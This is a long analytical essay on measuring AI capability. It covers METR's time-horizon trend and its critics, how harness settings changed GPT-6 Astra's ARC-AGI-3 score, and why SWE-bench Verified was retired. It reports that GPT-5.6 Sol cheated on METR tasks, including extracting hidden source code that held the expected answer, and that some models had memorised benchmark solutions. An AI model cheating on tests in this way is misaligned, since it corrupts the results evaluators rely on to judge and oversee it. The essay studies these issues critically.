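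The slope matters most for the strongest models because the suite has few tasks they usually fail, and none longer than 30 hours. Results on shorter tasks therefore largely determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry shows that improving a model's results can shorten its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but when he changed its results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. Its few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length.

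Barry also refitted the curve under other assumptions. The table gives some of his results for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to these changes because it was closest to the upper end of the task suite.

| Method | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
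| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Barry adjusted for errors in the human times by adding more random error, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. He considers the result very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. He also tried several other curve shapes, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. Most reasonable choices lowered the 50 per cent horizon but left it within METR's confidence interval. He thinks task selection is a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

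The adjustment for errors in human times mainly lowers the newest models' horizons, so it lengthens the doubling time. Reducing every model's horizon by the same proportion would leave the doubling time unchanged. For example, if a line through two models released two years apart implies a doubling time of 131 days, cutting only the later model's horizon by 36 per cent, as the adjustment did for Claude Opus 4.6, lengthens the doubling time to about 148 days. The real trend uses more models and would probably change less.

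### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, that can only rise:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

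Here α is a model's ability, while β and f are the same for all models. In a fuller version, each task can be harder or easier than f predicts from its length, and the formula allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. When a model attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, whereas the usual formula implies about 60 per cent if runs are independent.

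The fitted curve was nearly straight over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that took a person half an hour was only slightly harder for the models than one that took two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To see how large the difference could be, suppose hypothetically that difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time, but by only 0.2 units per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes, and that models gain 1 unit of ability every six months. A tenfold increase in human time is about 3.3 doublings, so models would take about four months to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, and about 20 months to go from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

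To test their formulas, Nguyen and Fithian sorted the tasks into 79 families of related tasks and split the families into five groups. They predicted the results for each group from the other four and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both versions beat a straight-line formula with one slope for all models on all 12 scores. That straight-line formula had beaten METR's usual formula on 11 of them. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones all the curves nearly coincided. The flat stretch therefore affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest horizons.

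Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. Their ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's plot thus seems to be a good record of steadily improving ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are doubtful.

The distinction matters more for longer tasks. Like scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability has no natural unit, and f converts it into human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f should stay nearly straight for tasks that take people weeks. If f flattened again, horizons could rise sharply after a small gain in ability, and if it steepened, they could almost stop growing while models kept improving.

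### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

Critics object that METR's results depend on a handful of tasks. In 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so one or two extra successes could change a horizon noticeably. The new suite has more long tasks, but people have completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 that last eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

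The estimates of task length are rough. Barry compared estimates with timings on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80 per cent were within a factor of four of the true length. He expects the lengths of most of the longest tasks to be overestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data are often exaggerated. When he capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15 per cent, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't alone explain the long horizons.

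Kwa accepts that individual horizons are imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. But he argues that the trend doesn't depend on such precision. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time.

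That defence works well for the trend since 2019, but less well for the faster growth since 2024, which covers a much smaller range of horizons and relies more on long tasks. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. If METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Human times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's contractors are skilled, but Kwa says top engineers would be faster. The contractors also know less about each task than someone who works on the project every day. METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates human times, and Kwa notes that counting them would make tasks look longer. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25 per cent. These choices change the horizons, but have little effect on the doubling time if they change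 the times for short and long tasks by similar proportions.

### Training on similar tasks

Another objection is that developers know something about the tasks. METR has published short descriptions of many of them, so a laboratory could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to affect the trend. Horizons would then grow faster on METR's suite than on other work.

Only about 15 per cent of the tasks are fully public, and most models' 50 per cent horizons change by no more than 5 to 10 per cent when Barry leaves those out. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40 per cent. Almost all of that fall comes from leaving out five tasks from RE-Bench, a public benchmark of AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model seems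 to do particularly well on this type of task in general, and Barry suspects that the fall shows only how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

This is a good answer to the worry about leaked solutions, but it doesn't address training on similar tasks. A model trained on many cybersecurity exercises could improve as much on METR's private exercises as on its public ones. Kwa largely concedes the point. Developers can do reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score, so to avoid overestimating real-world performance, test designers would have to write more realistic tasks than the laboratories do, which he calls hard.

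### Other curves through the same points

Some critics accept the measured horizons but argue that they aren't enough to determine which curve the growth follows. An exponential, a curve that rises faster than an exponential and one that levels off can all fit the horizons of recent models about equally well, but their forecasts then diverge widely.

METR replies that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects curves that level off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

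The reply explains why METR draws an exponential, but doesn't show that the exponential will continue. Suppose horizons follow the formula E/(1 + E/1000), where E is the horizon in hours on a pure exponential, and so level off at 1,000 hours. When E is 10 hours, the formula gives 9.9, a difference no current measurement could detect. When E reaches 1,000 hours, about 2.4 years later at a doubling time of 131 days, the formula gives 500.

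Growth could also speed up. Kwa finds it plausible that an AI able to do anything people can do would have an infinite horizon, in which case horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. But there is little data on how much faster. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, AI that can automate coding arrives in 2028 or 2050, depending on the assumption about this acceleration.

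### Work outside the suite

METR has applied the same method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If horizons for screen use also doubled every 196 days, they would lag software by about three to three and a half years. As with the species-area law, the exponential form seems to transfer better than the constants.

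For some work, models' success doesn't reliably fall as tasks take humans longer, so the time-horizon method has little to measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa mentions a puzzling case from software, where a job's price on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs.

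METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

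| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest, and this difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. At a doubling time of 131 days, it equals about 20 months of progress.

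None of the three rules clearly gives the model's true capability. Counting cheating as failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems but removes all the results for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

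METR does not consider any of the values a robust measurement. It based its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but the assessment can't also be an independent test of the trend because it partly relies on it.

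### Measurements in late 2026

By May 2026, METR's suite was too easy for the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff thought none of the designs were useful.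 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A program can check most code and mathematics, so these tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning. Continued growth on them is therefore weak evidence about work whose quality is harder to judge. The same limitation applies to METR's finding earlier that month that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this finding came from an index of easily checked benchmarks, not from time horizons.

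In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on the same day as METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, and that the gap is widening. He says the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

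Naam's comparison seriously challenges forecasts that extend METR's trend to everyday research, but not the trend on METR's own tasks. One weakness of the comparison, which METR's suite avoids, is that staff decide which tasks to give a model and may choose harder ones as models improve. The measured horizon could then grow slowly even if the models were improving quickly.

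## How the purpose of a test changes the score

METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring the same attempts in different ways. How a model runs during a test can change its score just as much. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of games with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another.

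### The games and the scoring rule

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, where players can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work them out by acting. Before including a game, ARC Prize checked that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish it. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

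For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed, h, by the number the model took, a, and squares the result:

(h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A model could therefore score about 63 per cent by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than people need. It could instead score 67 per cent by matching people on the first four levels of every five-level game and failing the last.

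### What the harness lets the model keep

A language model has no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend anything the model needs again. This matters a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of moves.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

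OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning from earlier moves, and compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

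| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | $26,098 | 98.6 per cent | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent | $37,317 | 98.4 per cent | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 per cent | $40,705 | 99.9 per cent | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent | $48,090 | 98.4 per cent | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | $38,166 | 98.0 per cent | $21,298 |
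| None | 35.2 per cent | $49,791 | 96.7 per cent | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap between their scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Effort changes the score a lot with the Standard harness but very little with the other, so two researchers studying the value of extra reasoning could reach opposite conclusions from the same model and games. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

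### What ARC Prize and OpenAI concluded

ARC Prize built the benchmark to show how close AI is to general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. In its view, a system with that ability wouldn't need help prepared for the test. In early trials, ARC Prize took harnesses that researchers had designed around three public games and tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The official leaderboard therefore excluded such harnesses at first.

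Retained reasoning and compaction differ from harnesses made for the benchmark because they contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied to OpenAI by ruling out such harnesses but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

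ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, which compares models through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter, which tests how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but declined to call Astra a general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

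OpenAI wanted to show what its model can do as customers use it. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 per cent, and a footnote explains the change of settings. But the page's table lists that score beside 7.8 per cent for Sol and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from ARC Prize's own harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7 against 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score for Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8 per cent at that setting with the Standard harness.

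Mixing up the sets of games causes similar errors. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3 per cent on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent on the semi-private ones. NVIDIA reports that its own agent system scored 100 per cent on the public games, but *ARC-AGI-3* notes that anyone can get that score by replaying human moves. It is also unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

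### What a system would do if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. A model that refuses to write hacking software may therefore still be able to write it. A failure is evidence that a capability is missing only if the test gave the model a proper chance to succeed.

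Whether the Standard harness was a fair test of Astra depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system. Suppose someone solving a long puzzle forgets everything after each move except what she has written down. If she fails, she may still be good at puzzles, but she has shown that she can't solve this one from notes alone. ARC Prize cares about that narrower ability too, because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to work under those conditions.

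The human testers, however, remembered their own reasoning between moves. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use exactly the same procedure for people and AI, but the Standard harness gives the AI the same information as people without the same memory. ARC Prize could reply that a person's memory is part of the person, whereas software outside the model stores the AI's past reasoning. That distinction is reasonable for studying the model alone, but not for finding out what a customer's system will do.

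### Upper bounds, typical performance and controlled comparisons

A safety assessor wants to know the most that a determined user could get a model to do. She therefore needs strong elicitation, which means switching off refusals, providing good tools, allowing repeated attempts and perhaps training the model further on the task. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills without its usual safeguards for this reason. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program works without its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Sol solved 55.9 per cent in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9 per cent chance of success, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four. Sol's failures evidently clustered on the same tasks, so the single-attempt score is a poor guide to how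 much retries would add.

Any such test can show only the minimum a model is capable of. An assessor might consider a model dangerous if it can score 90 per cent on these games. From the Standard results alone, she would have wrongly put Astra below that threshold. The scores were still rising at the highest level of effort, which was a sign that Astra might be able to score higher. To argue for an upper bound, she would need evidence that better tools, more attempts and further training had stopped helping.

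A buyer wants to know how well the model will usually perform on her own work, with its safeguards on and at a price she can afford. The released version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, so the scores without safeguards overstate what she would get. OpenAI's table also reports the best score at any effort level, but she has to choose a level beforehand. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant if she uses OpenAI's recommended settings than if her software connects to several companies' models through a plain interface. Price may matter more than either score, since Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

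ARC Prize's table comes close to a controlled experiment, since each row keeps the model, games and effort the same, but the harnesses differ in both retained reasoning and compaction. Separating their effects would require runs that change only one of them at a time. Comparing two models is harder still, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. A harness that removes this reasoning for every model may handicap some more than others. Running each model with both harnesses could show whether the ranking changes.

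OpenAI's launch page shows how much this choice can matter. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour, using a generic harness without its products' extra protections "for a fair comparison". Sol's rate of bad outcomes was 22.0 per cent and Astra's was 2.4 per cent. With the automatic review that OpenAI normally provides, the rates were 4.3 and 1.8 per cent. Astra is safer in both comparisons, but Sol's rate is about nine times Astra's in the first and little more than twice Astra's in the second.

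### From answers to abilities

Even when everyone runs a test in the same way, evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score becomes evidence of capability only through a theory of how capability produces answers. They describe five such theories, all developed for testing people:

- Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, so capability is average performance.
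- Item response theory adjusts for the difficulty of the questions.
- Cognitive diagnostic models estimate separate skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. If the chance of a slip is 10 per cent and the chance of a lucky guess is 20 per cent, someone with both skills gets it right 90 per cent of the time and someone missing either gets it right 20 per cent of the time.
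- Bayesian network models also let skills depend on one another.
- Response time models take account of speed. For AI, speed often reflects the hardware, but the amount of reasoning a model does might be a useful substitute.

Jo and Wilson applied the first four theories to seven open models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks, and its ability estimate from item response theory was lower on the task with easier questions.

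The scores differed more between the two theories of separate skills. The Bayesian network gave the AI models markedly higher scores for social reasoning than the cognitive diagnostic model did. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The network included a further skill, world knowledge, which could explain those failures instead. Both methods scored the same answers, so the difference came from the researchers' assumptions about which skills each task needs, and the experiment doesn't show which assumptions are right.

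The experiment therefore supports Jo and Wilson's claim better for profiles of skills than for rankings. Average accuracy and item response theory would usually have identified the same best model. Some of the disagreement between them is unsurprising, because only item response theory adjusts for difficulty.

Their account of error bears directly on Astra's two scores. Human testing mostly treats errors as random, so they average out over many questions. The errors of AI systems also shift systematically with the wording, the settings and the context. Jo and Wilson express this roughly as

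score = capability + wording effect + settings effect + context effect + random error

Testing Astra on ten times as many games would reduce the random error but not the gap between the harnesses. Averaging the two headline scores would give 81.3 per cent, which would not measure performance under either way of using the model. Even this formula is too simple for Astra, because it adds the effects together, and the harness's effect was more than twice as large at low effort as at maximum effort.

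Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in an Evaluation Card, stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether their conclusions hold under other plausible theories. A card for each column of OpenAI's table would have made the mismatch between harnesses obvious. OpenAI would still have had to decide which harness to use, since that depends on what readers want to know.

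### When people disagree about good output

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) argues that as AI systems grow, people often stop agreeing on what counts as success. The metric in a scaling law is a proxy for how good a model's output is for its users, which depends on who they are and what they are doing. Predictive typing that suits casual messages, for example, may not suit a scientific paper. As datasets and user groups grow, they include more communities, and it becomes more likely that some of them want things the metric ignores or even penalises.

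Diaz and Madaio worry that different groups of users would choose different metrics. This differs from the familiar problem of a system that makes more mistakes for some groups, which an evaluator can find by applying one metric to each group separately. Suppose 90 per cent of users want long, detailed answers and 10 per cent want short ones, and both groups approve of 60 per cent of a small model's answers. A larger model writes longer answers, so approval rises to 80 per cent in the first group and falls to 40 per cent in the second. Average approval still rises from 60 to 76 per cent, so a curve of averages would show improvement.

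The argument shows that a law for one metric need not be a law of improvement for everyone, but showing that larger models actually get worse for anyone would require measurements for each group. It also assumes that bigger datasets bring in new communities, which is plausible when a company expands into new countries but less so when it collects ten times as many pages from the same websites. A model can avoid some conflicts between people's preferences by giving short answers to those who ask for them. This is harder when one output has to serve everybody, such as a decision about what people may post on a shared forum.

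The argument is much weaker for tasks with checkable answers. A player either completes a level or doesn't, whatever anyone's values are. People can still disagree about how much credit the result deserves. If a model completes a level with twice as many actions as a person, it gets 25 per cent under ARC Prize's rule, 50 per cent if the ratio isn't squared, and 100 per cent if only completion counts. The choice of scoring rule changes the score without changing what the model did, like the choice of metric in the debate over emergence.

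Programming falls in between, because a program can pass every test and still be unpleasant to maintain. When OpenAI tested Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it told the model to avoid unnecessary complexity and excessive test files, and to produce "clean, mergeable code". Programmers may disagree about those qualities even if they agree on whether the program works. A scaling law for correct code could hold for all these programmers, but its value to each would depend on how much else they want from the code.

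### What a standard protocol secures

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on one protocol, with the same harness, prompt, settings and scoring rule for every model. Jo and Wilson consider a similar view, that benchmarks are engineering tools that work best when simple and standardised, but reply that a standard benchmark still contains assumptions about what to measure, and that these cause trouble when people use its scores for other purposes.

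A standard protocol makes scores comparable. The rise from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent can't be due to retained reasoning or compaction, since neither run used them. But a protocol can be hard to follow. ARC Prize's policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and every Astra run in its table cost more.

Even when models' scores are comparable, the differences between them may not persist in use, where the work and software are different. OpenAI's table suggests that they persist only in part. Astra beat Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, but by 0.3 points (61.2 against 60.9) on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4 per cent and Sol 18.1 per cent. A buyer who relied on the ARC-AGI-3 comparison would have been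 roughly right about Astra's lead on AutomationBench but would have greatly overestimated its lead on the Intelligence Index.

The Provider Adapter doesn't solve this problem either. OpenAI argues that its settings best match real-world use because its products use them, but a puzzle game still differs from office work when the settings are the same. An evaluator could test transfer directly by scoring several models with both harnesses, then checking which scores better predict how well the models do customers' work. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, which will provide part of the data, but someone would still have to measure how well the models do that work.

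## SWE-bench Verified, from standard test to retirement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from work that programmers had already done, whereas ARC Prize wrote its games for testing. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change, in one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the change, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

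A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The other already passes and should still pass, to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. Most of these tests came with the original repair, so they were written to check that particular solution.

SWE-bench Verified became popular because its tasks were real software work, scoring was automatic, and the score looked like the share of real bugs a model could fix. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the SWE-bench family the foundation for evaluating language models on software engineering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, the leading American labs and many Chinese ones competed for small leads on SWE-bench Verified.

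### Two versions of the benchmark

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, some of them nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one whose hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI asked 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and discarded the 68.3 per cent in which any of the three saw a serious problem. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

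With the same harness, GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original SWE-bench and 33.2 per cent of Verified. Verified contains fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing impossible tasks probably explains much of the gain. A chart that joined results from the two sets would show the score doubling without any change in the model.

| Date | Models | Original set | Verified |
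|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Best agents | 20 per cent | – |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 16 per cent | 33.2 per cent |
| Early 2025 | Leading models | – | 40 to 52 per cent |
| August 2025 | Best model | – | 74.9 per cent |
| February 2026 | Best model | – | 80.9 per cent |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 95.0 per cent |

The early 2025 range comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The last figure was reported by a developer and is listed in *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells coding tools. Harnesses also changed over this period. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when the company upgraded its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026.

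### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or 82 problems:

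- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so any repair that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other problems.

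The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 kept failing them. Unfair tests are a common reason for such failures, so the figure isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. But o3 consistently solved those, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions.

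If the 82 problems were impossible and all the others fair, no model could score above 83.6 per cent. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent would then mean that failures on fair problems had fallen from about 10 to 3 per cent, a large improvement despite the apparent slowdown. But Claude Fable 5's reported score is 95.0 per cent. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what those tests required or already known it.

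OpenAI has evidence that some models had memorized details of the problems or their repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models over 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the repair, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled specific repairs.

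This shows that each of these models had seen at least some of the problems in training. It doesn't show how many, because OpenAI published selected examples and no overall rate. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. That may be right, but earlier models had probably seen some problems too, so exposure would explain the gains only if newer models benefited more from it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason for the withdrawal, since leaked answers can make rivals look better.

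### The successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 similar ones are held out, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI obtained from startups. The average repair changes 107 lines across about four files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. The open-source projects have licences that may deter companies from training on their code.

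OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Part of that rise comes from differences in how people ran the test. The 23.3 per cent is GPT-5's score at medium effort, with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9 per cent with those limits and 41.8 per cent in the main results of Deng and colleagues. Measured from 41.8 per cent, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists the company's own runs, the best of which scored 61.5 per cent.

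OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the whole public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

Models can pass some broken tasks, for example when the tests are too incomplete to reject an unfinished repair. A model that scores 80.3 per cent fails only 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agents judged broken. Morph reports that Scale AI released a checked set of 642 public tasks in September 2026.

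### Four reasons for a rising score

A higher score on either benchmark could have several causes, and each should leave different traces.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Better ability | Similar gains on new or private tasks, run with the same harness |
| Leaked test items | An advantage on old tasks that disappears when they are disguised |
| Training aimed at the format | Gains on new tasks of the same kind, but little gain on other programming work |
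| Scoring errors | Expert reviewers who disagree with the automatic result |

**Leaked items.** In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the issues, reordered the code, rewrote the parts near the fault, and renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also tested one model on 110 tasks created after its release.

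| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8 per cent | 66.8 per cent | 116 per cent |
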